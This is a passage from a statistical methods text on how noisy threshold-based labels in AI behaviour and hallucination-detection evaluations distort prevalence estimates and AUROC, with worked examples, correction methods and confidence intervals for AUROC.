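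Rare behaviours are the main concern. Suppose there are 1,000 items and the share with a true rate above $x$ is $(1-x)^{19}$. The average rate is then 0.05, and 135 items exceed a threshold of 0.1. The evaluator draws 25 samples per item and labels an item positive if at least 3 show the behaviour. The expected results are as follows.

| | positive label | negative label | total |
|---|---|---|---|
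| true rate above 0.1 | 92 | 43 | 135 |
| true rate 0.1 or below | 82 | 783 | 865 |
| total | 174 | 826 | 1,000 |

The measured prevalence is 17.4 percent instead of 13.5, and 47 percent of the positive labels are wrong. The flipped-share formula is fairly accurate here, predicting that 13.7 percent of items get the wrong label when 12.5 percent do. The bias formula overestimates the excess in measured prevalence, predicting 5.7 percentage points when the actual excess is 3.9, because the density falls steeply within one standard error of the threshold. With 105 samples per item, the bias formula is closer, predicting an excess of 1.4 points when the actual excess is 1.2.

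The tie rule can matter more than either effect. With 20 samples per item, a count of 2 falls exactly on the 0.1 threshold, and about 132 of the 1,000 items would have that count. The evaluator would report 125 positives if ties were labelled negative and 256 if they were labelled positive.

One alternative to hard labels is to add up each item's posterior probability of exceeding the threshold, as Kher and colleagues do. The expected total is correct if the prior matches the real spread of true rates. A uniform prior gives far too much weight to high rates, so with 25 samples per item the expected total in this example is 311, more than twice the correct number. Fitting the prior to the whole set of items, as Tironi and colleagues do with their Beta curves, should bring the total much closer to the correct number.

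### Items that barely pass

About 80 of the 174 positive items in this example have exactly 3 occurrences in 25 samples, a measured rate of 0.12. Their average true rate is 0.089, which is below the threshold. This difference is due to regression towards the mean. When an evaluator selects items for their high results, some of those results were high by luck, so a second measurement tends to be lower.

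The size of the effect is easy to calculate here. The assumed spread of true rates is a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has the same influence as 20 extra samples at the overall average of 0.05. The expected true rate of an item with 3 occurrences is therefore

$$\frac{25\times 0.12 + 20\times 0.05}{25+20} = 0.089.$$

Only 35 percent of these items really exceed the threshold. If the evaluator drew 25 fresh samples from each, 37 percent would get a positive label again.

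Across all 174 positives, the average measured rate is 0.164 and the average true rate is 0.113. A developer who retrained the model and retested only these items would probably see a large improvement even if the retraining had done nothing. Retesting the same items on the original model would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

### Requiring the whole interval to be above the threshold

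A stricter rule labels an item positive only if its entire confidence interval lies above $t$. With 20 samples, $t = 0.5$ and a 95 percent Wilson interval, an item then needs at least 15 occurrences instead of 11 to be labelled positive.

| true rate | chance of a positive label: measured rate above 0.5 | chance of a positive label: interval above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 2% |
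| 0.60 | 76% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 80% |

For a fixed number of samples, the interval rule is equivalent to a higher pass mark, so it gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. In the rare-behaviour example, it requires 6 occurrences in 25 samples. It labels only 25 items positive, about 2 of them wrongly, but misses 112 of the 135 items whose true rates exceed 0.1. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so Mellenbergh and colleagues treat choosing the best pass mark as a separate problem from counting the errors.

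A negative label under this rule means only that the evaluator has not shown the rate to be above the threshold. An item whose true rate is above the threshold is more likely to get a positive label when the evaluator takes more samples. If the true rate is 0.6, the chance of a positive label is 13 percent with 20 samples and 46 percent with 80. Prevalences measured with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable, even for the same items.

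Some evaluators might leave an item unlabelled if its interval contains the threshold. With 20 samples and evenly spread true rates, this would remove 43 percent of the items. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but they would cover only items that are easier to label.

### Requiring a significant increase

Evaluators who study the effects of training often compare a model with an earlier version. They label a behaviour positive if the increase in its rate is statistically significant, for example if the measured increase is more than 1.645 standard errors (a one-sided test at the 5 percent level). This rule has no fixed threshold, because any true increase, however small, will be significant with enough samples.

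Suppose the rate of some behaviour stays at 0.10 for 500 items and rises from 0.10 to 0.12 for another 500. Let $\Delta$ be the true increase and $\text{SE}$ the standard error of the measured increase. The chance of a positive label is approximately $\Phi(\Delta/\text{SE}-1.645)$. For the unchanged items, this is 5 percent at any sample size. For the others, it is the power of the test, which rises from 16 percent with 200 samples each before and after training to 65 percent with 2,000 each.

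The last column below shows what happens if a positive label also requires a measured increase of at least 0.05.

| samples per item, before and after | positives, significance only | positives, significance and minimum increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 104 | 103 |
| 2,000 | 349 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 525 | 0 |

When labels depend on significance alone, the number of positives increases fivefold because larger samples give the test more power, even though the true rates are the same in every row. If the minimum increase is also required, extra samples move the labels towards a stable answer, in this case that no behaviour has increased by 0.05.

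In their benchmark for forecasting misalignment, Chen and colleagues asked each model 200 questions before and after fine-tuning and found that an average shift of about 0.005 could be statistically significant. They therefore also required a minimum increase, based on how much each model drifts when trained on harmless data. In a simulation that varied the number of samples per question, the share of positives still rose a little, from 19.5 percent with 5 samples to 22.9 percent with 80. For models that barely drift, the minimum is close to zero, so the label depends mainly on the significance test.

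A minimum increase is itself a threshold, so the labels of items near it can flip for the same reasons as before. If an item's true increase is exactly 0.05, its measured increase will fall above or below that value about equally often, no matter how many samples the evaluator draws. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval for the increase to lie above 0.05. That would prevent most false positives near the minimum, but it would miss many increases only slightly larger than 0.05.

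## What wrong labels do to AUROC

The AUROC compares every labelled positive with every labelled negative, so one flipped label changes many comparisons. If a truly negative item is labelled positive, ranking it below any labelled negative counts as an error, even where that ranking is right. The resulting error in the AUROC depends on how many labels are flipped and which items they belong to.

### Flips that are unrelated to the score

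Let $A$ be the AUROC a forecaster would get against the true labels. Suppose that a share $a$ of the labelled positives are truly negative, and a share $b$ of the labelled negatives are truly positive. Suppose also that labelling errors are independent of the score within each true class, so that mislabelled true negatives have the same score distribution as other true negatives, and likewise for true positives. A random pair of one labelled positive and one labelled negative then falls into one of four groups, depending on the true class of each.

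| labelled positive is | labelled negative is | share of pairs | chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly positive | truly negative | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| truly negative | truly negative | $a(1-b)$ | ½ |
| truly positive | truly positive | $(1-a)b$ | ½ |
| truly negative | truly positive | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

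$$A_{\text{obs}} = A(1-a-b) + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this mixture formula in a different way, using the average of the two error rates at each cut-off. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives $A_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-a-b)(A-\tfrac12)$. Wrong labels of this kind therefore move every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and the AUROC of a forecaster who is guessing stays at 0.5.

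The shares $a$ and $b$ are not the same as the flip probabilities. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $\rho_+$ the probability that a true positive loses its label and $\rho_-$ the probability that a true negative gains one, then the observed prevalence is $\pi_{\text{obs}} = (1-\rho_+)\pi + \rho_-(1-\pi)$, and

$$a = \frac{\rho_-(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{obs}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\rho_+\,\pi}{1-\pi_{\text{obs}}}.$$

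*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a simpler formula for the observed AUROC, $A(1-2q)+q$, when each label flips with probability $q$. The derivation assumes equal numbers of positives and negatives, in which case $a$ and $b$ both equal $q$ and the two formulas agree.

The two formulas give different results when positives are rare. Suppose 220 of 1,000 items are truly positive and 5 percent of the labels are flipped at random. About 11 positives are then labelled negative and 39 negatives are labelled positive, so 39 of the 248 labelled positives are wrong ($a=0.157$), but only 11 of the 752 labelled negatives are ($b=0.015$). A true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.75, while the simpler formula predicts 0.77.

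The gap can be much wider. In one setting that Ielanskyi and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 94 percent of the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, so only 6 percent of its answers were errors for a detector to find. If 5 percent of all the labels flipped at random, 45 percent of the labelled errors would be correct answers, and an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.66. The simpler formula would give 0.77.

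### The ceiling under threshold noise

When labels come from a threshold, flips are related to a good forecaster's scores, because most flips occur among items with true rates near $t$, which a good forecaster ranks in the middle. A truly negative item mislabelled as positive therefore scores higher than most other negatives, so the chance of ½ in the second row of the table is too low. The chance in the third row is too low for the same reason.

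The effect is easiest to calculate for a forecaster who knows each item's true rate and uses it as the score. This forecaster's AUROC against the noisy labels is the ceiling AUROC. An item's chance of a positive label rises with its true rate, so no forecaster can do better on average without seeing the samples behind the labels.

To calculate the ceiling, we can treat each sample as a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the behaviour present if the number is below the item's true rate $p$. If $K$ is the smallest count that earns a positive label, the item is labelled positive exactly when $M$, the $K$-th smallest of its $n$ numbers, is below $p$. Labelling an item from $n$ samples is therefore the same as comparing its true rate with a random threshold $M$. If the tie rule and $n$ give $M$ a mean of $t$, its variance is about $t(1-t)/n$. An item's label flips if its true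 rate lies between $t$ and its own value of $M$.

The forecaster who knows the true rates loses a comparison only if the labelled positive has the lower rate. Let its rate be $p$ and its dividing line $M$, and let the labelled negative have rate $q$ and dividing line $M'$. The comparison is lost if

$$M < p < q < M'.$$

For given lines with $M<M'$, the pairs $(p,q)$ that satisfy this fill a triangle of area $(M'-M)^2/2$. The average of $(M'-M)^2$ is twice the variance of $M$, and half of that comes from cases with $M<M'$, so the average area is $\text{Var}(M)/2$. Multiplying by $f(t)^2$, the square of the density of items at the threshold, gives the probability of a lost comparison, and dividing by $\pi(1-\pi)$ restricts it to pairs with one positive and one negative label:

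$$1-\text{ceiling} \approx \frac{f(t)^2\,t(1-t)}{2n\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The number of flips scales with the distance between the dividing line and $t$, and the loss of AUROC scales with the square of that distance. Quadrupling the samples halves the distance, which halves the number of flips and cuts the loss to a quarter.

If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $t=0.5$ and $n$ is odd, $M$ is the median of $n$ random numbers, which has variance $1/(4(n+2))$. The result is then exact:

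$$\text{ceiling} = 1-\frac{1}{2(n+2)}.$$

Direct integration confirms this for small $n$. With one sample, the chance of a positive label is $p$. Pairs in which the labelled positive has the higher rate have a total probability of $\int_0^1 p\,(p-p^2/2)\,dp = 5/24$. Dividing by ¼, the share of pairs in which a given item is positive and the other negative, gives 5/6. With three samples, the chance of a positive label is $3p^2-2p^3$, and the corresponding integral is

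$$\int_0^1 (3p^2-2p^3)\left(p-p^3+\tfrac12p^4\right)dp = \frac{9}{40},$$

so the ceiling is 9/10. The formula gives the same two values.

The table compares this ceiling with the AUROC of a perfect forecaster if the same number of flips fell at random.

| samples per item | flipped labels | ceiling, threshold flips | perfect forecaster, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 0.833 | 0.750 |
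| 3 | 18.8% | 0.900 | 0.813 |
| 21 | 8.4% | 0.978 | 0.916 |
| 85 | 4.3% | 0.994 | 0.957 |

In the running example, with 21 samples, threshold noise lowers the best possible forecaster's AUROC by about 0.02. Using the 8.4 percent flip rate in the mixture formula would give a loss four times as large.

Rare behaviours have a lower ceiling. In the example with 1,000 items, a threshold of 0.1 and 25 samples per item, nearly half of the positive labels were wrong. The exact ceiling is 0.90, although the approximation predicts 0.87. A forecaster who gets 0.88 on those labels may have little room to improve, even though 0.88 is well below 1. Taking 105 samples per item raises the ceiling to 0.97. If the density at the threshold in the running example were only 0.3, with half the items still positive, the loss would be about 0.002, which is small enough to ignore.

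### When two forecasters change places

Evaluators often care more about which of two forecasters has the higher AUROC than about either AUROC itself. Random label flips preserve that order on average, because they shrink both AUROCs towards 0.5 by the same factor. With 22 percent positives and 5 percent of labels flipped, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.79 and 0.75. The narrower gap is harder to detect.

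This also means that a developer can train a forecaster on randomly flipped labels and still aim for the highest AUROC on the correct labels. But the AUROC changes in jumps, so developers usually optimise a smoother penalty on the score difference in each pair. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the best forecaster stays the same under flipped labels if the penalties for a difference of $z$ and of $-z$ add up to a constant. For other penalties, including the common logistic one, the flipped labels introduce extra terms that may change which forecaster is best.

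The guarantee also holds only on average. In any one dataset, one forecaster may happen to rank the items whose labels were flipped well and another may rank them badly. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that a single draw of random label noise therefore acts like a bias towards some methods, unless the evaluator averages over several draws.

Threshold flips can reverse the AUROC ranking of two forecasters even with unlimited items. The next table applies the running example's labels to two invented forecasters. The first scores items only by which side of the threshold their true rate is on, so all items on the same side get the same score. The second scores items by their true rate, except that it gives all items between 0.45 and 0.55 the same score.

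| what the forecaster knows | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, labels from 21 samples |
|---|---|---|
| only the side of the threshold | 1.000 | 0.916 |
| the true rate, except between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.995 | 0.977 |

The order of items within a true class affects the AUROC computed with noisy labels but not the one computed with true labels. This is because an item with a rate of 0.95 is much more likely to have a positive noisy label than one with a rate of 0.55. The noisy AUROC therefore partly measures how well a score ranks items by rate within each class. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model misbehaves might prefer that, but an AUROC for "above the threshold" is supposed to measure only how well the score separates items above the threshold from those below it.

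Menon and colleagues (2016) study label noise that varies between items. If the noise is arbitrary, the best ranking against the noisy labels may not be the best against the true ones. They prove that the same ranking is best against both if no item has more than a 50% chance of being mislabelled and flips become more likely towards the boundary between the classes, subject to a condition on how the flip probabilities of the two classes differ. Threshold labels with the dividing line at $t$ fit this description.

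The theorem gives little help in comparing two imperfect forecasters. It bounds how far a forecaster is from the best true AUROC, based on how far it is from the ceiling on noisy labels. If the prevalence is unchanged, the bound is the distance from the ceiling multiplied by $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip probability of any item. In the running example, the labels of the prompts closest to the threshold flip 49 percent of the time, so the multiplier is about 54. The theorem therefore allows a forecaster 0.01 below the ceiling to be 0.5 below a perfect AUROC. With 20 samples and ties counted as negative, the label of an item just above 0.5 flips 59 percent of the time, so the theorem does not apply.

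Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for flips that depend on the item. In the notation used here, it is

$$A_{\text{obs}} = A_{\text{right}}(1-a)(1-b) - A_{\text{wrong}}\,ab + \frac{a+b}{2},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC among correctly labelled items and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC among mislabelled items, measured against their true labels. It shows that a labeller's bias can affect two methods differently if they rank the mislabelled items differently. But the formula still assigns a chance of ½ to pairs with one wrong label. For the forecaster who knows every true rate in the running example, that chance is 0.90, so the formula gives 0.916 when the real figure is 0.978. Their simulation on synthetic data found no practical bias in the formula, but it could not have exposed this problem unless the flips depended on the scores.

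*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) derives the average and worst-case effects of wrong labels on AUROC for balanced data. If $e$ of $N$ labels are wrong at random, the AUROC shifts by about $(e/N)\,|2A-1|$ on average, which is the balanced formula of Ielanskyi and colleagues in another form. Simulations with 5, 10 and 20 percent random errors matched this formula. If the errors depend on the score, the shift can reach $2e/N$, whatever the original AUROC. With 50 wrong labels among 1,000 and a true AUROC of 0.80, the average shift is 0.03 and the worst is 0.10.

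Label errors lower AUROC most when they fall on items with extreme scores, such as the positives that a detector ranked highest. The effect is larger when positives are rare, because mislabelling one top-ranked positive lowers AUROC by about 1 divided by the number of positives. In a set of 1,000 items, that is 0.002 if half are positive, but 0.017 if only 60 are.

### When the score and the label share samples

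So far the forecaster has had no access to the samples that produced the labels. A detector might, for instance if an evaluator runs a model 21 times on each prompt, labels the prompt from those runs, and also gives the detector a statistic calculated from them. Random variation in the runs then moves the score and the label in the same direction, which raises the AUROC.

In the simplest case, the detector's score is the measured rate itself. The table uses the even spread of true rates and a threshold of 0.5.

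| score | AUROC, $n=1$ | AUROC, $n=3$ | AUROC, $n=21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true rate | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.978 |
| measured rate from $n$ fresh samples | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.957 |
| measured rate from the labelling samples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Computing the score from the same samples that set the labels gives a perfect AUROC by construction, higher than the true rate itself would get. This would happen even if every item had a true rate of 0.5 and there was nothing to predict. A score based on only one of the 21 labelling samples would then still get 0.588 instead of 0.5. An AUROC above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check whether the scores and labels share data, although chance can also produce one in a small set.

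Using separate samples for the score and the label removes this inflation, but not errors that the two share for other reasons. If one judge model both labels the responses and supplies the detector's score, any type of response it misjudges will get both a wrong label and a wrong score, even on new samples. Amit and colleagues warn of the same problem in tests of model confidence, citing work by Santilli and colleagues on label errors that share a bias with the scores.

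### Evidence from hallucination detection

Researchers who build hallucination detectors often use a measure of the model's uncertainty as the score and "the answer was wrong" as the label. To decide which answers are wrong, some use ROUGE or BLEU, which count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and others use a judge model. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared these labelling methods on question-answering sets and found that they disagreed substantially, both about individual answers and about which detector was best. On the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and CoQA, detector rankings differed mainly between judge models and word-overlap measures.

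To see how much a researcher could gain from this, they chose the most favourable labelling method for each of 14 detectors. They then compared how often each detector reached the top three across datasets with how often it did so under labels from a mix of judges. Thirteen of the 14 improved. A score based on the least probable token in the answer rose from 12.5 to 50 percent. Even answer length, which involves no analysis of the content, rose from 31 to 56 percent.

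Some of the label errors clearly depended on length. Standard implementations of ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word phrases, return zero if either the answer or the reference is a single word, and those of BLEU return zero if either has fewer than four words. Many reference answers in these sets are one or two words long, so a correct short answer can get the label "wrong". Because many uncertainty scores also vary with length, these label flips are related to the score, and the mixture formula does not cover that case.

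Judge models agree with each other more, but they are also noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 verdicts per answer by varying the judge model and prompt and by sampling repeatedly, then calculated a detector's AUROC separately for each set of verdicts. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04 in some settings, or roughly plus or minus 0.08 at 95 percent confidence. They recommend averaging the AUROCs from several judges. Averaging over four judges cut the standard deviation by about half, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

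The halving follows arithmetically from how they estimated it. They drew judges at random from the 14, with replacement, and the average of four such draws has half the standard deviation of one. This method would not reveal a mistake common to all 14 judges. When they looked at the 15 answers in the quiz set TriviaQA with the most disagreement, most had faulty reference data, such as "(Wild) at" as a reference for a question about wild cats.

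Averaging AUROCs also doesn't remove the bias towards 0.5, because the AUROC computed from each judge's labels is already too low. If three judges each mislabel 10 percent of a balanced set, independently and at random, and the true AUROC is 0.80, each judge's labels give an AUROC of 0.74 on average, and the mean of the three is also 0.74 on average. If the evaluator instead takes a majority vote on each label, only 2.8 percent of the labels are wrong and the AUROC is 0.78.

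Exact grading doesn't need judges. On COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most judges failed to reproduce the true ranking of detectors. Only the largest models, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT from tasks with a single correct output, such as multiplying matrices, so that a program can label each part of the answer.

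Few kinds of misbehaviour have a single correct output, however. Exact grading of each response would also not stop threshold labels from flipping.

### Correcting an AUROC for wrong labels

If flips are unrelated to the score, an evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve the mixture formula for the true AUROC:

$$A = \frac12 + \frac{A_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0.157$ and $b=0.015$, an observed AUROC of 0.748 becomes 0.80. The division also increases the standard error of the observed AUROC, here by a factor of 1.21.

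The noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate $a$ and $b$ (Menon et al., 2015), although some extra assumptions make an estimate possible. A direct way to estimate them is to recheck random samples of the labelled positives and labelled negatives with a much more reliable method. In this example, rechecking 100 labelled positives would give $a$ a standard error of 0.036, which contributes about 0.013 to the standard error of the corrected AUROC.

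This correction overestimates AUROC for threshold labels. In the running example, the forecaster who knows every true rate gets an AUROC of 0.978. Putting that figure into the formula with $a=b=0.084$ gives a corrected AUROC of 1.075, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. A weaker forecaster's result might be just as inflated but stay below 1, and then the evaluator would have no sign of the error.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the reference test for a disease is sometimes wrong. If they know how often it errs among the sick and the healthy, they can correct the results for a new test in much the same way. Otherwise, they can treat the true disease status as unobserved and estimate all the error rates together from several tests. Two yes-or-no tests on one group of patients give three independent numbers, too few for the five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates per test).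 Three tests give seven numbers for seven unknowns. An evaluator could do the same with three judge models.

These methods usually assume that the tests' errors are independent given the true status. The assumption fails if mild cases are hard for every test, and items near a threshold are like mild cases. If an evaluator in the running example labels every prompt twice, each time from 21 fresh samples, the two labels will disagree on 11.8 percent of prompts. Assuming independent errors at an equal rate, the evaluator would infer that 6.3 percent of the labels in each set are wrong, but the real figure is 8.4 percent. The estimate is too low because the two labels tend to be wrong on the same prompts, so they agree more often than the assumption predicts.

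A correction better suited to threshold labels uses the fact that the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The evaluator calculates the AUROC with labels from all 21 samples, then again with labels from a random 11 of them, and extrapolates to an unlimited number:

$$A \approx \frac{21\,A_{21} - 11\,A_{11}}{10}.$$

For the forecaster who knows the true rates, the two AUROCs are 0.978 and 0.962, and the estimate is 0.997, close to the correct value of 1. The method needs scores that don't use the labelling samples and that change gradually with the true rate. The scores of the forecaster who knows only which side of the threshold each rate is on don't change gradually, so the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and the estimate would be 0.947 instead of 1. The method also magnifies random error in the two AUROCs, so it works best with many items.

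## Standard errors and confidence intervals for AUROC

Even with correct labels, an AUROC has a standard error. Suppose a forecaster gets an AUROC of 0.801 on 95 positives and 331 negatives. The standard error is about 0.029, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.745 to 0.857. This calculation assumes that the labels are fixed and the items are independent. The true standard error is usually larger when items share a model or a dataset, or when labels would change with fresh samples.

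The 426 items form 31,445 pairs of one positive and one negative. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the AUROC would be 0.002. But each positive appears in 331 pairs, and one with an unusually low score can rank below the negative in most of them. The 31,445 pairs therefore carry about as much information as 190 independent pairs.

### Why the rarer class limits precision

Each positive beats some share of the negatives, with ties counting half, and the AUROC is the average of these 95 shares. Each negative also loses to some share of the positives, and the average of those 331 shares is the same AUROC. Both sets of shares contribute sampling error:

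$$\text{Var}(\text{AUROC}) \approx \frac{\sigma_+^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_-^2}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma_+^2$ is the variance of the shares among positives and $\sigma_-^2$ the variance among negatives. With unlimited negatives, the evaluator would know each positive's share exactly but would still have only 95 shares to average.

*Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) quotes a rough approximation that sets both variances to $A(1-A)/4$, where $A$ is the AUROC. In the example, this approximation gives a standard error of 0.023, with 78 percent of the variance coming from the positives. The standard error of 0.029 comes from a formula that allows the two variances to differ.

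### Hanley and McNeil's formula

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists this formula for the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (P-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (N-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{PN}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. A positive that scores above a share $v$ of the negatives scores above two random ones with probability $v^2$, so $Q_2$ is the average of $v^2$ over the positives. The average of $v$ is the AUROC, $A$, so $Q_2-A^2$ is the variance of $v$. In the same way, $Q_1-A^2$ is the variance, across negatives, of the share of positives that score above each one.

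An evaluator who has the scores can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ by counting. For other cases, Hanley and McNeil offered a shortcut that needs only the AUROC and the two class sizes. It assumes that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, with a higher mean for positives. The lowest of several exponential variables is any given one with probability proportional to its rate (1 divided by its mean). If negatives have rate $A$ and positives have rate $1-A$, the negative is the lower of a pair with probability $A$, as it should be. Among two positives and one negative, the negative is lowest with probability

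$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{A+2(1-A)} = \frac{A}{2-A}.$$

For $Q_2$, a negative must be the lowest of one positive and two negatives, and the other negative must then be below the positive:

$$Q_2 = \frac{2A}{2A+(1-A)} \times A = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

With $A=0.801$, $Q_1$ is 0.6681, $Q_2$ is 0.7125 and $A^2$ is 0.6416. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.159 + 94\times0.0265 + 330\times0.0709}{31{,}445}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16+2.49+23.39}{31{,}445}} = 0.029.$$

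The last term, which reflects how much the positives differ from each other, makes up 90 percent of the numerator, so adding more negatives would barely reduce the standard error.

| positives | negatives | standard error at AUROC 0.801 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 331 | 0.029 |
| 95 | 662 | 0.028 |
| 95 | unlimited | 0.027 |
| 190 | 331 | 0.021 |
| 213 | 213 | 0.021 |

The last row has the same total number of items as the first.

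Hanley and McNeil found that normal, gamma and exponential scores gave nearly the same standard error at a given AUROC. They applied the formula to one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal. Calculating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the ratings gave a standard error of 0.032, the shortcut gave 0.031, and fitting normal distributions gave 0.030.

The two classes in that example were nearly the same size. The shape of the distributions matters more when the class sizes are uneven. The exponential model implies that the shares vary more among positives than among negatives. The mirror-image model, which reverses the scores and swaps the classes, implies the opposite.

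| distribution of scores | 95 positives, 331 negatives | 213 of each |
|---|---|---|
| exponential | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| normal, equal variance | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| mirror image of exponential | 0.022 | 0.021 |

All these figures are for an AUROC of 0.801. The shortcut's standard error of 0.029 is cautious if the normal model is closer to the truth, but we cannot tell from the AUROC and class sizes alone which model fits. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) describes a modification by Newcombe that replaces both $P$ and $N$ in the numerator with the average class size. This treats the two exponential models alike and gives 0.026. The shortcut is useful for checking a published AUROC or planning a study, but anyone who has the scores can avoid its assumption about how they are distributed.

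### DeLong's method by hand

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) estimates the two variances directly from the items' shares, without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. The six items from the earlier pair-counting example are enough to show the arithmetic.

| positive | share of negatives it beats | negative | share of positives it loses to |
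|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3/3 = 1.000 | 0.6 | 1.5/3 = 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 2.5/3 = 0.833 | 0.3 | 3/3 = 1.000 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.2 | 3/3 = 1.000 |
| average | 0.833 | average | 0.833 |

The next step is to calculate the sample variance of each column, dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of items. This gives 0.0278 for the positives and 0.0833 for the negatives. Each variance is then divided by its class size, and the results are added:

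$$\text{Var} = \frac{0.0278}{3} + \frac{0.0833}{3} = 0.0370, \qquad \text{SE} = 0.192.$$

Most of the variance comes from the negative with a score of 0.6, which scores below only half of the positives, while the other two negatives score below all of them.

*powerROC* (2025), which describes a tool for calculating sample sizes, explains that the estimated AUROC is approximately normally distributed when there are many items, and that the symmetric (plus-or-minus) interval is based on this approximation. With only six items, that interval runs from 0.456 to 1.211, even though an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

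### Resampling the items

In the item bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly samples from the original items with replacement, keeping each item's score and label together. The evaluator computes the AUROC of each of, say, 2,000 such samples, then takes the standard deviation of these values as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a confidence interval.

The plain bootstrap draws from all items together, so the number of positives varies. With 95 positives among 426 items, most resamples would contain between about 78 and 112 positives. This matches a study that samples items without fixing the class sizes. The stratified bootstrap always draws 95 items from the positives and 331 from the negatives, which matches a study that fixes the class sizes in advance. Here the choice changes the standard error by less than 1 percent.

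The choice between plain and stratified resampling matters more when positives are very scarce. If 5 of 100 items are positive, about 0.6 percent of plain resamples contain no positives, so their AUROC is undefined. Stratifying avoids this, but it cannot make up for having only five positives.

The six-item example has 729 equally likely stratified resamples, few enough to list them all. Their AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.170, compared with DeLong's standard error of 0.192, and the percentile interval runs from 0.444 to 1. The bootstrap's standard error is smaller partly because it treats the three items in each class as the whole population. The difference shrinks in larger sets, and *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* reports good agreement between bootstrap estimates and simple variance formulas.

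### When AUROC is close to 1

If every positive scores above every negative, all the shares in DeLong's method are 1 and both variances are zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. The bootstrap gives the same result, since every resample is also perfectly separated. In Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015), *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, the sum of three measurements perfectly separated 26 patients with cystic fibrosis from 41 people unlikely to have it. Zapf et al. suggest changing the data slightly so that the variance is not zero.

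A forecaster with a true AUROC below 1 can still separate a small sample perfectly. Under the exponential model, a forecaster with a true AUROC of 0.9 perfectly separates five positives from five negatives about a third of the time. An evaluator who sees perfect separation can set the lower confidence limit at the AUROC that would produce it only 2.5 percent of the time, as in a Clopper–Pearson interval. With 20 items in each class, this limit is about 0.94 under the exponential model.

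The standard error can be too small even when the estimated AUROC is below 1. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) notes that the variance of an estimated AUROC is largest near 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. A forecaster who gets a high AUROC by luck therefore also gets a standard error that is too small. The Wald interval for a rate has a similar problem when a count is low by luck. Hanley and McNeil advised against symmetric intervals when the equivalent number of independent pairs, multiplied by $1-A$, is below 5. For an AUROC of 0.9 with 20 items in each class, the product is 3.4.

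The logit interval addresses this by working with $\text{logit}(A)=\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, which has no upper or lower limit and whose variance depends less on $A$. Schalk et al. (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, give the interval as

$$\text{logit}(A) \pm 1.96\,\frac{\text{SE}}{A(1-A)}.$$

Converting both ends back with $1/(1+e^{-x})$ always gives values between 0 and 1, but the interval is undefined when the AUROC is exactly 1.

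Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, proposed a simpler interval that needs only the AUROC and the total number of items $n$:

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{0.75n-1}}.$$

The formula comes from an upper bound on the variance when the classes are equal in size. A version for small samples adds a continuity correction of $1/(2n)$ on each side.

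The table compares the intervals, using the Hanley–McNeil shortcut for the standard error in the first two rows.

| 95 percent interval | AUROC 0.9, 20 positives, 20 negatives | AUROC 0.801, 95 positives, 331 negatives |
|---|---|---|
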